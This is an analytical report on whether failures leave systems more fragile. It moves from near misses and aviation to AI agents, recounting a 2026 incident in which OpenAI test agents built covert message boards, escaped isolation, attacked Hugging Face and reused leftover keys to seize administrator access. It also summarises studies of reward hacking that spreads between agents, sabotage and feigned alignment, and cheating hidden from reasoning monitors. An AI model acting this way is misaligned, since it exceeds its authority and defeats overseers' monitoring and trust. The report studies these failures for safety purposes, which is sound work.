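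| Who responds first | Ordinary outages that become serious | Difficult outages that become serious | Serious failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 2% | 20% | 2.2 |
| AI agents | 1% | 60% | 1.6 |

The company would record fewer serious failures even though it had become three times as likely to mishandle a difficult outage. If those outages are also the ones that could ruin the company, switching to agents could do more harm than good.

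### Does complexity breed fragility?

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, extends the argument to civilisation as a whole. If technology keeps developing indefinitely, Manheim proposes, society will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause its complete collapse becomes almost certain. The simplest version of the argument describes a system that needs every one of its parts:

chance that the system fails = 1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − Fₙ)

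Each F is the chance that one part fails, independently of the others. If every part has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a system with 10 parts has a 9.6 per cent chance of failing and a system with 100 parts has a 63 per cent chance. A farm once needed a family, draft animals and a blacksmith, and could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and when a server fails, the neighbours may lose it too.

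If each of the 100 parts had an independent spare with the same 1 per cent chance of failing, the system's chance of failing would drop from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. Complexity alone is therefore not enough to make a system fragile, and Manheim accepts that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be. The hypothesis also assumes that at least one vital system keeps giving up resilience for efficiency, that society never becomes rich enough to afford plenty of spare capacity, and that weak points are hard to find in advance. Manheim says the hypothesis fails if any of these assumptions is wrong.

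Firms have an economic incentive to keep too few backups. A firm can lose no more than its own existence, even if its failure harms many others, so it will spend less on resilience than would be best for society. Backups can also share a hidden weakness. Carmakers had tried to protect their supply chains, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory.

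Manheim also argues that rare failures can be more dangerous than frequent ones. Frequent failures expose a weakness while the system is still simple enough to fix. A moderate investment in safety makes failures rarer without removing the weakness, so the system keeps growing and more people depend on it by the time it fails. As with banks in calm years, fewer near misses do not show that a system has become safer.

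Manheim's argument gives little support to the view that nobody can measure fragility. The paper recommends looking for fragile systems and strengthening them, and the carmakers could have found the shared factory by asking their suppliers where the pigment came from.

### Systems that improve under stress

A system might benefit from some failures if they expose weaknesses that are still easy to fix. Jin and Lee (2025) make this argument in the position paper *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*. In their terms, a robust system withstands a shock, a resilient one returns to its earlier state, and an antifragile one becomes better at handling later shocks. They want developers to keep exposing AI systems to rare events under controlled conditions after release, because passing a test before release is little evidence that a system can handle new kinds of attack.

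Jin and Lee define a "robustness gap" as the real value of the best available plan minus the real value of the plan that the AI system rates highest. Suppose a system rates plan A at 102 and plan B at 100, so it chooses A. Its estimates leave out a rare disaster, and A is actually worth 60 while B is worth 99, so the gap is 39. An antifragile system would narrow this gap as it met more shocks.

They conclude that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex AI systems, but their theorem proves only that in any setting with at least three possible states and two steps, one can construct a set of mistaken beliefs that leads to a disastrous plan. It doesn't show that any actual AI system holds such beliefs, or would keep them after more training.

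The evidence that AI systems can gain from failure is also limited. Developers already have people repeatedly test a model by writing inputs that fool it, then train the model on those inputs. Jin and Lee accept that such examples show only part of what they mean by antifragility. They also note that new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) often appear within days of an update. A model that has learned to resist one jailbreak may be no better at resisting the next.

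They recommend stress tests in simulations or at small scale, where a failure does no lasting harm. They also want developers to keep conventional safeguards, and they do not want them to welcome every kind of failure. The claim that such tests strengthen a system is about fragility. Testing it requires measuring the system's chance of failure before and after the stress tests, using shocks that the developers have not trained it to handle.

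### Reassured by a lucky escape

A near miss can improve a system only if someone treats it as a problem. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version of the story. Participants rated the manager similarly for the near miss and the success, and both ratings differed significantly from those for the failure.

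Further experiments tested whether near misses affect people's own choices. Participants made day-to-day operating decisions in an exercise where a vehicle's wheels could be damaged. In one experiment, participants received data on past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses, according to the paper's electronic companion. Across these experiments, people who knew about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option.

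This could be reasonable learning, since a Bayesian would also count a success as evidence of safety. But Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the calculated probability of failure from how risky a situation feels. They found that near misses made the situation feel safer, and that people took more risk even when they had not lowered their estimate of the probability.

How much an escape should reassure people depends on why it happened. Suppose each approaching hurricane has a 1 in 4 chance of hitting a town, and three in a row turn away. The chance of that was 42 per cent, so it gives little reason to change the forecast. It also provides no evidence about whether the town's houses could withstand a direct hit. A homeowner who stops putting up storm shutters after the third escape has made the house more fragile, even though no storm has hit it.

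Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took fewer precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises during hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise.

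The same three researchers had already studied hurricanes and floods in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011). Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that near misses made both professional risk experts and members of the public less likely to protect themselves, so training in risk evidently does not fully prevent this effect.

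Other researchers found a related effect in gambling. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses* describes two wheel-of-fortune experiments, with 51 and 104 participants. People felt luckier when the wheel stopped close to a large penalty and less lucky when it stopped close to the jackpot, although they neither won nor lost anything in either case. This is only indirect support, because people who feel lucky don't necessarily neglect precautions.

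AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, says research is "unequivocal" that near misses reassure people more often than they alarm them. Studies of farmers are much less clear. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, which examines how Irish agricultural students perceive the risk of injury, reviews studies in which near misses made farmers more cautious and others in which they made farmers less cautious, and cites three of the same studies for both conclusions. The experiments give good reason to expect complacency after an uneventful near miss, but people in a particular workplace may respond differently, so their response needs to be checked.

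### Airlines and the Potomac collision

The best field evidence on whether near misses reduce later accidents comes from airlines. Madsen and colleagues compared American carriers' safety records from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those with no clear sign of serious danger.

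Airlines heeded near misses such as fires on board and ice on the wings, according to a Newswise release on the study. They paid less attention to kinds of near misses that had not yet led to an accident, such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary.

Some of the improvement after accidents may be a return to normal, since an airline often does better after an unusually bad year whether or not it has learned anything. Airlines may also have had little to learn from some of the less dramatic incidents. Still, the results match the experiments, because airlines improved after the near misses that people would most easily see as disasters that almost happened.

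On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated, reports in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that safety data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had not analysed the data adequately or corrected the problem in time.

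At least one near miss had alarmed people. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* describes how an aeroplane had earlier come within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing. Air traffic control set up a working group on helicopters, which recommended moving or removing helicopter Route 4. The FAA did neither, and closed the part of the route closest to the airport only after the collision.

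The earlier near miss left both aircraft undamaged and the airspace as dangerous as before. It reduced uncertainty about the route, at least for the working group, but fragility would have fallen only if the FAA had followed the group's advice. Cook says local staff can adapt to many faults, but the staff here could not move a flight path on their own authority. People had also foreseen this danger and had data on it, whereas Perrow's normal accidents arise from combinations that nobody foresaw.

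### Will AI warning shots prompt action?

Many people concerned about AI hope for a "warning shot", an AI failure that frightens people into acting before a much worse one occurs. There is a reasonable case for expecting such warnings, because weaker AI systems may try to do something dangerous and fail many times before any system is capable enough to succeed.

The essay *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024) objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone who doubts the danger can point to the lack of harm. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It could do neither, and many people found the threats funny. The essay argues that as developers patched the behaviour and the public got used to it, everyone stopped seeing it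 as a warning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also expect people to draw the wrong conclusion. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a terrorist using AI to create a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that they must be free to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. COVID-19 could have led to a worldwide ban on the riskiest virus research, since experts were unsure whether the pandemic had begun with a laboratory leak. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such research largely continued, and that the subject may have become harder to deal with because it is now more political.

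They describe the world's response to signs of danger from AI as "a collective shrug". They wrote this in August 2025, mostly about laboratory tests and misbehaving chatbots, so it does not cover the response to the security incidents of 2026.

Their most useful comparison is with Apollo 1, the spacecraft that caught fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967, killing its crew. NASA's engineers understood every component, and they traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the next seven crews sent to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies cannot trace failures this way, because nobody understands a model's inner workings well enough. The companies instead retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. If they are right, a company may take a warning seriously and still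 be unable to make its system less fragile.

They also praise the FAA for thoroughly investigating every crash. But the Potomac collision followed years of close encounters on which the FAA had failed to act. People in aviation seem to learn much more reliably from crashes than from near misses, and anyone counting on harmless AI warnings needs people to learn from near misses.

### Measuring the response

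All this supports the resilience engineers' claim that equipment alone does not determine fragility. We can add people to the calculation with one more term:

chance of disaster in a shock = chance that the equipment fails × chance that staff then fail to recover

These invented figures show how a near miss could change each part:

| Condition of the system | Equipment fails | Staff then fail to recover | Disaster in a shock |
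|---|---|---|---|
| Before the near miss | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Equipment intact, staff relax | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Equipment damaged, staff do nothing | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Damage leads to repair, a stronger design and better training | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |

In the most dangerous of these cases, an inspector who looked only at the equipment would find nothing new. The near miss that did physical damage leaves the system four times safer than it was at the start, because people respond by strengthening it.

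Reliability engineers can reply that the chance of recovery can be measured too. A company could run surprise drills and record how often staff bring the system back under control. If they succeeded in 45 of 50 drills before a near miss and 30 of 50 afterwards, the drop would be very unlikely to be luck. With only ten drills before and ten after, a fall from nine successes to six could easily be chance, so a few exercises a year would not be enough.

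People's attitudes to near misses can also be measured. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 people, for how readily someone takes a near miss as a sign of weakness rather than strength. Scores on the scale predicted how people responded to a disaster scenario. But individual scores may not predict what a safety team decides. According to an article on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, researchers still need to study which interpretation prevails when people with different experiences of near misses make a decision together.

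Some systems thinkers also want indicators of this kind. The essay *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), which borrows its title from a book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its managers and regulators. It examines whether each of them can see what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act. For example, if an AI agent can falsify the logs a company relies on to watch it, the company loses much of its ability to see what the agent is doing.

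Drills have limits. Staff may try harder than usual if they suspect that an outage is an exercise, and they can't rehearse a combination of faults that nobody has imagined. Results also go out of date as people leave and systems change. These are reasons to date every fragility estimate, specify which shocks and staff it covers, and report a wide range for unfamiliar shocks. The objection therefore succeeds against a permanent, all-purpose score for a piece of equipment, but not against measuring how a particular system and its staff cope with a specified shock.

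If AI agents take over responding to outages, their part of the response may be easier to measure than people's. A company can run the same simulated outage thousands of times with identical copies of an agent, before and after an incident, without tiring them or giving them practice. The results will be a good guide only if the agents behave in a simulation as they would in a real outage.

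## Whether partial failures make AI systems easier to break

A cracked column stays cracked until someone repairs it, but a company can restore an AI model exactly if it keeps a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. If a partial failure leaves an AI system weaker, the damage must lie outside the weights, or further training must have changed them. Agents (AI models that take actions on a computer) might leave files and passwords behind or influence other agents that read their work, and the software around the model might stay faulty. In each case, a later failure could instead have come from a weakness that existed before the first one.

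### What agents left behind at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

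According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent left a note in an internal service that supplies software packages. The note asked other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had used it to reach the internet, and on 26 June they gained administrator access to it. Staff investigated an alert the next day but decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy use put the service out of action.

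OpenAI rebuilt the service on 5 and 6 July, which also wiped the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July. The next day agents found a different way onto the internet and set up a new board.

| Stage | What people then repaired | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| May to 4 July: agents create the first board and take over the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed a shared password and blocked the routes it knew about | Flaws that nobody had found, and models that had trained while the board existed |
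| 8 to 13 July: agents create a second board and attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face replaced some of the stolen passwords; OpenAI had not yet connected its agents to the attack | Keys and code that agents had left in the package service |
| 19 July: agents use these leftovers to regain administrator access | OpenAI stopped the tests, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began a full rebuild | The models themselves, which OpenAI later shut down and locked away |

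The events of 19 July are the clearest example of residual damage. The agents were running on a different model, in a separate test. They found the keys and code in a part of the service that anyone on the network could read, and used them to become administrators again. They then took control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. An agent looking for a shortcut on 19 July could use a working key instead of having to find a flaw itself, as it would have had to on 7 July. METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so this part relies on OpenAI's own account.

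### Would the agents have got in anyway?

The leftovers made the 19 July break-in easier, but agents might have succeeded without them. OpenAI reports that on the same day another group of agents took control of a machine through a publicly known flaw in its operating system.

The test also made misbehaviour more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, which made each about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. The agents rarely gave up, and they lacked the instructions and controls that OpenAI builds into its commercial products. When the company later added these to the same kind of test, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding computers fell, in some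 cases by a factor of 100 or more.

The people who studied the board also had a selection problem. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat, so we would expect agents that read the board to misbehave more than others even if reading it had no effect.

But the board clearly made the agents more capable. METR found that together they reached milestones they could not have reached alone. Greenblatt (2026), a co-author of the investigation, explains in a summary that the agent that founded the second board passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. This successor sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

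Messages on the board changed some agents' decisions too. One agent stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's computers might be unauthorised. It carried on after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Others read about the attack on the same board and refused to take part.

The impossible tasks and missing safeguards probably explain why so many agents kept looking for a way out, while the board and the leftovers explain how they got so far so quickly. To measure the two effects separately, someone would have to run the same test on identical agents, with leftovers in only some runs.

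### Cheating that spreads between agents

Controlled experiments of this kind exist for a milder form of misbehaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code was faulty, and correct code could not pass it. An agent could act honestly, by reporting the fault or submitting correct code and failing, or it could break the instructions and cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

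When Vaid had agents work alone, only 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Some of that gap could come from the problems rather than from the record. If one problem was unusually easy to cheat on, a team working on it would tend to cheat both early and late, even if no agent influenced another. Vaid dealt with this by controlling what the record contained:

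| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

This is close to the forced-failure experiment that separates damage from prior weakness. The agents in each row were copies of one model, and the experimenter decided which would see a cheat, so something in the record must have caused the difference. The team had become more fragile, although none of its agents' weights had changed.

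Suppose ten GPT-4.1 agents take turns at a problem, and each cheats at the rates in the table. If they can't see one another's work, we would expect 0.9 cheats in total. If they share a record and the system accepts every cheat, we would expect about 3.5. The chance of at least one cheat is 61 per cent in both cases, so a company that only checked whether any agent cheated would miss the difference.

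Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that saw these cheats still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and many cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. But even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass a test that honest code always fails. Catching a cheat therefore solves only part of the problem if other agents can still read it.

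Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent in each that cheated in every round. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the table above, because Vaid chose only the first cheater in each network and the others began cheating on their own. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share that cheated after three rounds was 12 per cent instead of 30.

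Something similar happened at Google DeepMind, though nobody had planted a cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One of them found a way to get false proofs past the automatic checker. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good technique found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. There was no comparison group without a library, so we can't tell how many agents would have found the trick on their own.

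These results show that one agent's failure can make others more likely to fail, but a company would have to test its own model in its own setting to find the rate for its agents. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat. The effect also depends heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

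### Failures that become part of the model

Cheating changes an agent's weights only if the developer then trains the model on what happened. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. That includes exploiting flaws in the grading, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, tested whether a model that learns to cheat also misbehaves in other ways. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early so that the tests appeared to pass. They then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. At intervals, they checked its behavior in situations unrelated to programming tests, including opportunities for blackmail and offers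 to help it copy itself out of the company's control.

Once the model cheated successfully in more than 2 per cent of attempts, its scores for bad behaviour rose on all of these checks at the same time. It gave deceptive answers and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 per cent of the time.

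The results of two mitigations suggest that the cheating contributed to the wider misbehaviour, rather than more training producing both independently. When the researchers prevented the cheating, the wider misbehaviour did not develop. When they added a single line to the training instructions saying that reward hacking was acceptable, the model still cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. So the wider misbehaviour depended on whether the instructions presented cheating as acceptable, as well as on the cheating itself.

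*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a commentary on the study, quotes the researchers' explanation. The model had already learned from its original training text that cheating and other bad behaviour go together, so learning to cheat brought out the rest. If that is right, both accounts of repeated failure are partly true, because the association was there from the start and the rewarded cheating turned it into behaviour. The commentary scorns the remedy, arguing that developers "have no fix" if they have to rely on rewording a prompt.

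The researchers also tried the standard remedy, which uses people's ratings to train a model to behave well in conversation. The model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved as an agent. A company that tested this repair only with chat questions would wrongly conclude that the model was sound. Training on more varied examples worked better.

The study's findings apply only partly to deployed models. The researchers taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work. Anthropic's commercial models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no misbehaviour on the same checks.

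OpenAI's investigation provides evidence from ordinary training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found that this kind of probing had become more common over a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

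This may be why wiping the message board in July achieved so little. The agents that created the second board ran on a model that had trained while the first board existed, and OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea more obvious to them. However, the model also grew more capable during that period, and there was no comparison run in which cheating went unrewarded. The Anthropic experiment makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible but cannot confirm it for a different model.

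Retraining can also hide a fault it was meant to remove. Vaid reviews work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who added a monitor of the model's written reasoning to the training reward. Under strong training pressure, agents kept cheating but stopped writing down their intent to cheat. In a follow-up by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), models learned to conceal cheating even when developers penalised only their final actions, and the hidden cheating spread to new tasks. A company could therefore see fewer incidents even though its model was just as fragile and harder to assess.

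### Faults in the software around a model

Most AI products combine a model with other software, such as a search tool that finds documents for it to read. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) catalogues 150 incidents in such systems. In 34 per cent of them, a failure in one part grew as it passed through others. For example, a search tool that returns irrelevant documents can lead the model to invent an answer.

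That figure describes how failures spread within an incident, and doesn't show that systems were weaker afterwards. Paul and Nandy took 97 incidents from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports. An incident had to have a documented cause and either affect users or set off an alert to staff, so minor faults that went no further are probably missing. They also left out failures that began outside the system, such as a cloud provider's outage, unless the system's design had made them worse. Both rules would tend to push the 34 per cent upwards.

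At least one of the incidents is hard to accept as described. Paul and Nandy report that a value of 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 when passed between two programming languages, so a check for exact equality failed and the system dropped 23 per cent of its results. But both languages ordinarily store those two values as the same number, so the check would have passed. The mistake may be only in the retelling, but the reports are anonymised, so outsiders can't check them.

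The incidents show that a system can be weak for a while without anyone knowing. In 51 per cent of them, the system kept producing wrong output that passed its automatic checks. Staff took an average of 4.2 days to notice such failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a routine job changed how the search tool indexed documents, and for nine days the product gave fluent answers based on irrelevant documents, until a user complained.

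A failure can also use up the spare capacity a system needs to withstand the next one. In 8 of the 10 incidents that began with one slow tool, the whole system's capacity fell by 60 to 80 per cent within minutes. While capacity was low, a surge in use that the system could normally handle might have brought it down. Capacity could return once the tool recovered, so this weakness lasts only as long as the repair takes.

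Paul and Nandy also built a test system with six components and introduced 23 kinds of fault, running each scenario 100 times with and without each type of protection. Because they caused the faults themselves, a shared earlier cause can't explain the results. A fault reached an average of 3.8 components without protection and 0.4 with circuit breakers, which cut off a component after repeated errors and send a standard reply in its place. Combining at least three protections cut the average recovery time from 28.7 to 8.4 minutes, though Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the comparison system had only basic monitoring. Companies already use simple measures such as automatic retries, so they would probably gain less.

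These experiments measure how far a single fault spreads. To find out whether the fault leaves lasting damage, an experimenter would have to let the system recover, introduce a second fault, and compare the result with what the second fault does to a copy that never had the first. That would be easy on a test system of this size, but a commercial product may have 20 or more components and people who intervene.

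### What a reset restores

Clearing an agent's memory can undo most of the damage. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. The figure fell to 39 per cent when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

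But a reset also restores any weakness the system started with. The fresh agents still cheated about a third of the time, and only a change to the instructions, the tests or the model could reduce that. Similarly, OpenAI's rebuild in early July blocked the routes that agents had used before, and three early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed, but the service was still easy to break in ways that OpenAI didn't know about.

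The saved copy must also be older than the damage. If staff take four days to notice a silent fault, yesterday's backup already contains it. At OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file to the package service on 20 April. Members of one team saw agents using the message board in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not realise what it was. By then, OpenAI had been training models alongside it for weeks. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) lists rolling a system back to an earlier safe state among the open research problems for AI agents. It also suggests checks between layers of a system, so that errors do not pass unnoticed from one to the next.

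Some repairs go further and could leave a system stronger than it was before the incident. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, and has extended its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It calculates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is useful, but the company had improved the monitor with hindsight and then tested it on the same events. A fairer test would use misbehaviour that the monitor's designers had not studied.

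On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack and moved the saved versions to restricted storage. It did not try to repair the model. This removed the immediate danger, but it also prevented METR's investigators from running the model, so they could not compare versions from before and after the message board appeared.

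## Whether AI incident records can reveal fragility

Researchers who cannot rerun a model can still study records of past incidents. To show whether an incident left a system weaker, a record needs to include which defences failed, which held, what damage remained and what people repaired. Hardly any AI incident records have fields for all four.

### What the records hold

Anyone can submit an entry to the AI Incident Database, which collects news articles and official documents about "harms or near harms" involving AI. By 19 September 2026, its incident numbers had reached 1697 and its report numbers 7977, or nearly five reports per incident. An entry can describe failed defences only if a journalist or an official has written about them. Two of the five incidents on the front page that day involved police officers who had used licence-plate readers to track women they knew. The officers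 abused a system that was working normally, so these cases don't show how easily it fails.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly wealthy countries, gathers its records automatically. As the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains, the data come from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) supplies the definitions. In an AI incident, an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. Near misses count as hazards, but so can a dangerous flaw that nobody has yet exploited. (Earthquake engineers use "hazard" for the shock, so a rise in the OECD's hazards does not mean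 that shocks have become more frequent.)

Governments can demand information that journalists cannot get. California's law on advanced AI, *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
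- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report.

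The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", such as deaths and severe disruption of critical infrastructure. For the most powerful models, a voluntary code of practice lists what a report should contain.

| Record | What an entry contains | Size or status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Description, date, organisations and people involved, linked reports | About 1,700 incidents |
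| OECD monitor | Linked news articles, type and severity of harm, industry, country | Draws on more than 150,000 articles a day |
| California | Date, reason the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | First summary due from January 2027 |
| New York | The same four items | First summary due from January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Chain of events, causes, safeguards that failed, the company's response | OpenAI has notified the EU about Hugging Face |

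The EU's list comes closest to covering what a fragility assessment needs, because it includes failed safeguards and the response. It has no separate item for which other safeguards held or what damage remains. A company reporting to California or New York could include all of this in its short description, but neither state's law requires it.

### Why counts mislead

Even a complete list of incidents would not reveal fragility by itself. The number of reports depends on four things:

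expected reports = systems in use × disturbances per system × chance that a disturbance causes failure × share of failures reported

Only the chance that a disturbance causes failure measures fragility. In this invented example, it halves while the number of reports doubles:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Disturbances per system | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a disturbance causes failure | 2% | 1% |
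| Failures | 200 | 200 |
| Share of failures reported | 25% | 50% |
| Reports | 50 | 100 |

Dividing the number of reports by the number of systems gives 5 reports per 100 systems in both years, so fragility would appear unchanged. To tell whether it changed, an assessor also needs to know how many disturbances the systems withstood and how many failures went unreported.

The number of AI incidents on record depends heavily on how hard people look for them. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It could do so because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and much unpublished information. A company that refused access would have looked safer. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident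 Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face attack, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The burst of disclosures that summer was therefore partly the result of more searching.

Incident records can also mislead about trends over time. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added a case about a Kansas police lieutenant, based on a news article from October 2022. Plotting incidents by date of entry would place it about four years late. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts news reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage of some is rising, while coverage of others comes and goes or declines. A decline could mean that systems have improved or that editors have lost interest.

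Other industries have estimated how many incidents go unreported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study that estimated that 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to American aviation authorities. A similar estimate for AI would let assessors correct their incident counts.

Comparing two independent lists of incidents gives an estimate of the total, including incidents on neither list. Suppose one list has 60 incidents, the other has 40, and 12 appear on both. The first list includes 12 of the second list's 40, or 30 per cent, which suggests that its 60 incidents are about 30 per cent of a total of 200. But the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both depend heavily on the news, so an incident that no journalist heard about will be missing from both. This shared reliance makes the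 lists overlap more than independent ones would, so the estimated total would be too low.

An absence of reports is weak evidence too. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to have models large enough for California's law to apply, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). If each averaged 1.5 critical incidents a year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that neither would have one in a given year. So a year without reports would rule out very little, even if both companies complied fully.

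### Why California received no mandatory report

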